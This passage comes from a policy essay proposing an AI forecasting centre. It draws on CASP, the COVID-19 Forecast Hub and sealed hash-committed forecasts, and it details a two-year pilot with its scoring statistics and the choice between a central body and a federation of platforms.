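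CASP has been just as useful for showing what AI can't yet do. Even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the protein complexes set as targets in 2024 to high accuracy, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*. Predictions for RNA were mostly poor unless a similar structure was already known, and AI methods did no better than older ones. Someone who knew only of AlphaFold's success in 2020 might have expected its methods to work for RNA within a few years.

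In CASP, the answers exist before anyone predicts them, so it is not a prospective test. But entrants cannot fit their methods to the answers as long as the laboratories keep their results secret. An AI centre could borrow the idea by asking evaluators to hold back each new model's scores for two weeks while forecasters estimate them. Staff at the model's developer could not take part. The exercise would supply dozens of outcomes a year at little cost, but it would measure how well people can infer a model's abilities from public information, which is easier than predicting the abilities of models that nobody has trained yet.

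### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub: many teams, one format

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub is closer to what an AI centre would do every day. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched it in April 2020. By May 2022 it had collected over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

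Each week, teams forecast deaths in every state for at least the next four weeks, giving each forecast as 23 quantiles. The organisers announced in advance that they would compare the forecasts with Johns Hopkins University's counts. Their reference forecast took the previous week's number as its median and based its spread on past weekly changes. They also combined the entries into one forecast, at first by averaging them and later by taking the median at each quantile. Teams with several models had to name one in advance as their main entry.

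In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) compared 28 models over 79 weeks. The combined forecast had 39% less error than the reference forecast. The best single model had 37% less, but nobody could have known in advance which model that would be. The combined forecast was also the only one to beat the reference in every location, although it ranked first less often than any other model. Of the 27 models other than the reference, nine did no better than it.

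The forecasts were least accurate when people most needed them. The models generally predicted too few deaths while a wave was growing and too many while it was receding, and combining the models did not remove this shared error. Across all teams, error was about 76% higher for forecasts made four weeks ahead than for those made one week ahead.

Forecasts of COVID-19 cases did worse than forecasts of deaths, perhaps because deaths follow cases, so case counts gave forecasters some warning. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024), only 7 of 22 teams beat the reference forecast at state level. During three major surges, the 95% ranges contained the outcome less than half the time. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. An AI centre should expect similar failures whenever progress suddenly speeds up, and should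 decide beforehand how poorly a forecast must perform to be withdrawn from public use.

The Hub was more lenient than RELM about corrections. Teams submitted or changed 6% of the forecasts more than 24 hours after the deadline. Cramer and colleagues scored the latest version if the team declared that it had fixed a coding error using only data available before the deadline. That was defensible in an emergency, but RELM's separate competition for corrected entries is safer for AI forecasts, because one announcement can change forecasters' views overnight.

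### Sealed forecasts

AI companies may refuse to publish forecasts that reveal product plans or admit risks, but they could still commit to those forecasts by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of each one. The standard function SHA-256 turns any text into a string of 64 letters and digits. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the string to the text, or to find two texts with the same string.

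Suppose a company believes there is a 12% chance that its new product will cause a serious incident in 2028. It adds a long random text to this forecast, calculates a single fingerprint for both, and deposits only the fingerprint in the registry. In 2029 it reveals the forecast and the random text. Anyone can then recalculate the fingerprint and check that it matches the one in the registry.

Without the random text, the seal would not hide the forecast. The registry fixes the wording of the question, so the only unknown is the percentage. A competitor could calculate the fingerprints of all 101 whole percentages in a fraction of a second and see which one matched. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a working system for AI forecasters that adds a 32-byte secret, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, too many for anyone to try.

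Sealing creates a new way to cheat. With ten yes-or-no questions there are 1,024 possible sets of answers, so a company could seal all 1,024, wait for the outcomes and reveal only the one that was all correct. The registry therefore has to verify who each entrant is, accept only one sealed forecast per question from each, and publish a running count of forecasts sealed and revealed. *Foresight Arena* limits each account to one entry per round but lets anyone open an account, so a team could enter under many names and advertise only its best result.

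A company could also refuse to unseal an embarrassing forecast, so the centre should give every unopened forecast a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. A company might still accept the bad score to avoid a scandal. In *sealed predictions a solution*, a pseudonymous developer called George describes a small website that prevents this by storing an encrypted copy of each forecast and publishing it automatically on a set date. Users cannot delete their forecasts, but George could decrypt them early. To reduce that risk, a centre could divide the key among five organisations so that any three of them, but no fewer, could open the copy.

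The best-known precedent comes from finance. In November 2009, a group at ETH Zurich led by the physicist Didier Sornette sealed forecasts of when several price bubbles would end. Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009) explain in *The Financial Bubble Experiment* that they did this to avoid influencing the markets and to answer the charge of picking out their successes. They posted fingerprints of the forecasts on a public preprint server, which dated them independently, and promised to reveal every forecast in May 2010. Within four days they added stronger fingerprints because of concern about the security of one of the originals.

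Sornette and colleagues kept their promise, but the results were hard to judge. Brazilian shares and gold changed course within the forecast periods, a bond index had done so just before the forecast, and cotton was still rising without a clear change. The test was only partly blind, because they had not defined success before sealing the forecasts and assessed the four cases partly with a "bubble index" they had developed more recently. Their third round, in *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2010), put 27 bubbles into a single document with one fingerprint, so they could not reveal some and hide others. A centre could require companies to seal their forecasts together in the same way.

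*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that an outside agency, rather than the companies themselves, produce the forecasts. The agency would run several AI forecasting systems with read-only access to every leading company's code, training runs and research notes, and regulators would act on the resulting probabilities. This would give earlier warning than sealed forecasts, which are opened after the event, but companies would have to disclose far more. Sealed forecasts are easier to start with because a company discloses almost nothing until the reveal date.

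### A two-year pilot

A pilot could run from 1 July 2027 to 30 June 2029 with three classes. The numbers below are one workable choice.

| | Quarterly capability measures | Yearly incident counts | Sealed company forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrants | 20: expert and superforecaster panels, platforms, AI systems and trend models | The same 20 | Five AI companies, compared with the other entrants' combined forecast |
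| Questions | 12 measures in each of 8 quarters: 96 | 15 counts in each of 2 years: 30 | 8 about each company in each of 4 half-years: 160 |
| Lock dates | The day before each quarter, from 30 June 2027 | 30 June 2027 and 30 June 2028 | 30 June and 31 December, from June 2027 to December 2028 |
| Answer | Seven quantiles | Seven quantiles | One probability |
| Reference forecast | The recent trend continues | Same as last year | The other entrants' combined forecast |
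| Result that counts as skill | The combined forecast has less error than the reference in at least 7 of 8 quarters | The combined forecast has less error on at least 20 of 30 counts, and on average in both years | On questions about themselves, companies have a significantly better average Brier score |

Seven quantiles per question is a compromise, since people can't fill in 23 each time as the Hub's models did. No more than three of the 12 capability measures should come from any one evaluator. Entrants could also answer some longer-term questions that wouldn't be scored. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) did this with questions that ran for more than about two years, and tracked the answers for later.

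If the quarters are independent, a combined forecast no better than the trend would win at least seven of eight only 3.5% of the time. A combined forecast that truly wins 90% of quarters has an 81% chance of passing, but one that wins 80% has only a 50% chance, so the pilot could miss real skill. An individual entrant has to win all eight quarters because, with 20 entrants and a standard of seven, there would be about an even chance that at least one passed by luck. Requiring eight reduces that chance to about 7.5%.

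If AI progress sped up throughout the two years, anyone who expected fast progress could beat the trend every quarter and finish with a perfect record. The pilot would have to continue through a slowdown to show whether such a forecaster had a good method or was lucky. Schorlemmer and colleagues list the minimum length of an experiment as an open question even for earthquakes, whose underlying causes change much more slowly.

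The incident class is an even weaker test. A forecast with no skill would win 20 or more of the 30 counts about 5% of the time, but only if the counts are independent. If a change in press coverage moved all 15 counts in a year together, such a forecast would win that many about a quarter of the time. A positive result should therefore count as provisional until results from more years confirm it. The class would be more useful for detecting overconfidence. If 19 or fewer of the 30 outcomes fell inside an entrant's 80% ranges, the ranges would almost certainly be too narrow, unless one shared cause explained most of the misses.

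For the company class, the centre should choose events that outsiders consider moderately likely, such as whether an outside evaluation will find a stated ability or whether a company will report more than a certain number of incidents. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculated how many independent questions are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a given lead in Brier score. Their figures assume that forecasts typically differ from the reference by 15 percentage points:

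| True lead in average Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,392 |
| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.03 | 155 |
| 0.05 | 56 |

These come from theory, since the paper's leaderboard is a simulation. With 160 questions, the pilot could detect a lead of about 0.03, which is large. Superforecasters led the public by 0.025 in ForecastBench's 2024 round, and detecting that gap would take about 222 questions. Each company would answer only 32 questions about itself, enough to detect a lead of about 0.07, so the pilot could judge the five companies together but not rank them.

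A lead would also not prove ordinary forecasting skill, because companies have inside knowledge and some control over the outcomes. Regulators may care more about bias. Suppose the companies gave each of the 160 events a 40% chance, so they expected 64 to happen. If those probabilities were right and the events were independent, 77 or more would happen only about 2% of the time. If all the events were unwelcome, a total that high would be good evidence that the companies understate their risks.

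The pilot should have practical targets too, such as settling 95% of outcomes within 90 days and opening every seal on time. If the board can't meet them with 286 questions, a larger centre would not be worth building yet.

### One institution or a federation

The argument for one central institution is that AI forecasting is scattered. *A center applying epistemic best practices to predicting & evaluating AI progress* proposed such an institution because few of the existing groups combine technical expertise, good forecasting practice and public legitimacy. A single centre could also enforce the same wording and deadlines everywhere. But it would take years to attract forecasters, and its work could stop if its funding ended.

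In a federation, Metaculus, the Forecasting Research Institute, AI Digest and others would keep their own forecasters and ask some questions in common. This has worked on a small scale. *Chimeric forecasting* asked users of Metaculus and Good Judgment Open to forecast national COVID-19 cases and deaths. It matched the questions as closely as possible to the Forecast Hub's, so that people's forecasts could be compared with those of computer models on the same outcomes.

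Standards are more likely to diverge in a federation of platforms than in a single centre. If one platform closes a question on Monday and another on Friday, a model released on Wednesday makes their scores incomparable. Platforms may also resolve the same question differently, and a person who forecasts on three of them would count three times in a combined forecast. Each platform also has an interest in its own forecasters scoring well.

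The best arrangement is probably for platforms to collect forecasts and a small central body to run the registry, the outcome board and the scoring. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) recommends a similar separation between the people who build risk models and those who evaluate them, and suggests assigning evaluators at random to limit conflicts of interest. The central body could also choose its outcome judges at random, excluding anyone who works for a platform with entries in the class being judged.

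A government could run the central body. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) proposes a public registry where companies would file their plans for possible AI emergencies, and an independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios. Companies with better plans might get lighter regulation or access to public computing power. The rotating panel would suit a forecasting centre, but the rewards would not, because rewarding companies for passing a threshold score would encourage dishonest forecasts. A government could require companies to take part and leave the scoring to a body it can't overrule.
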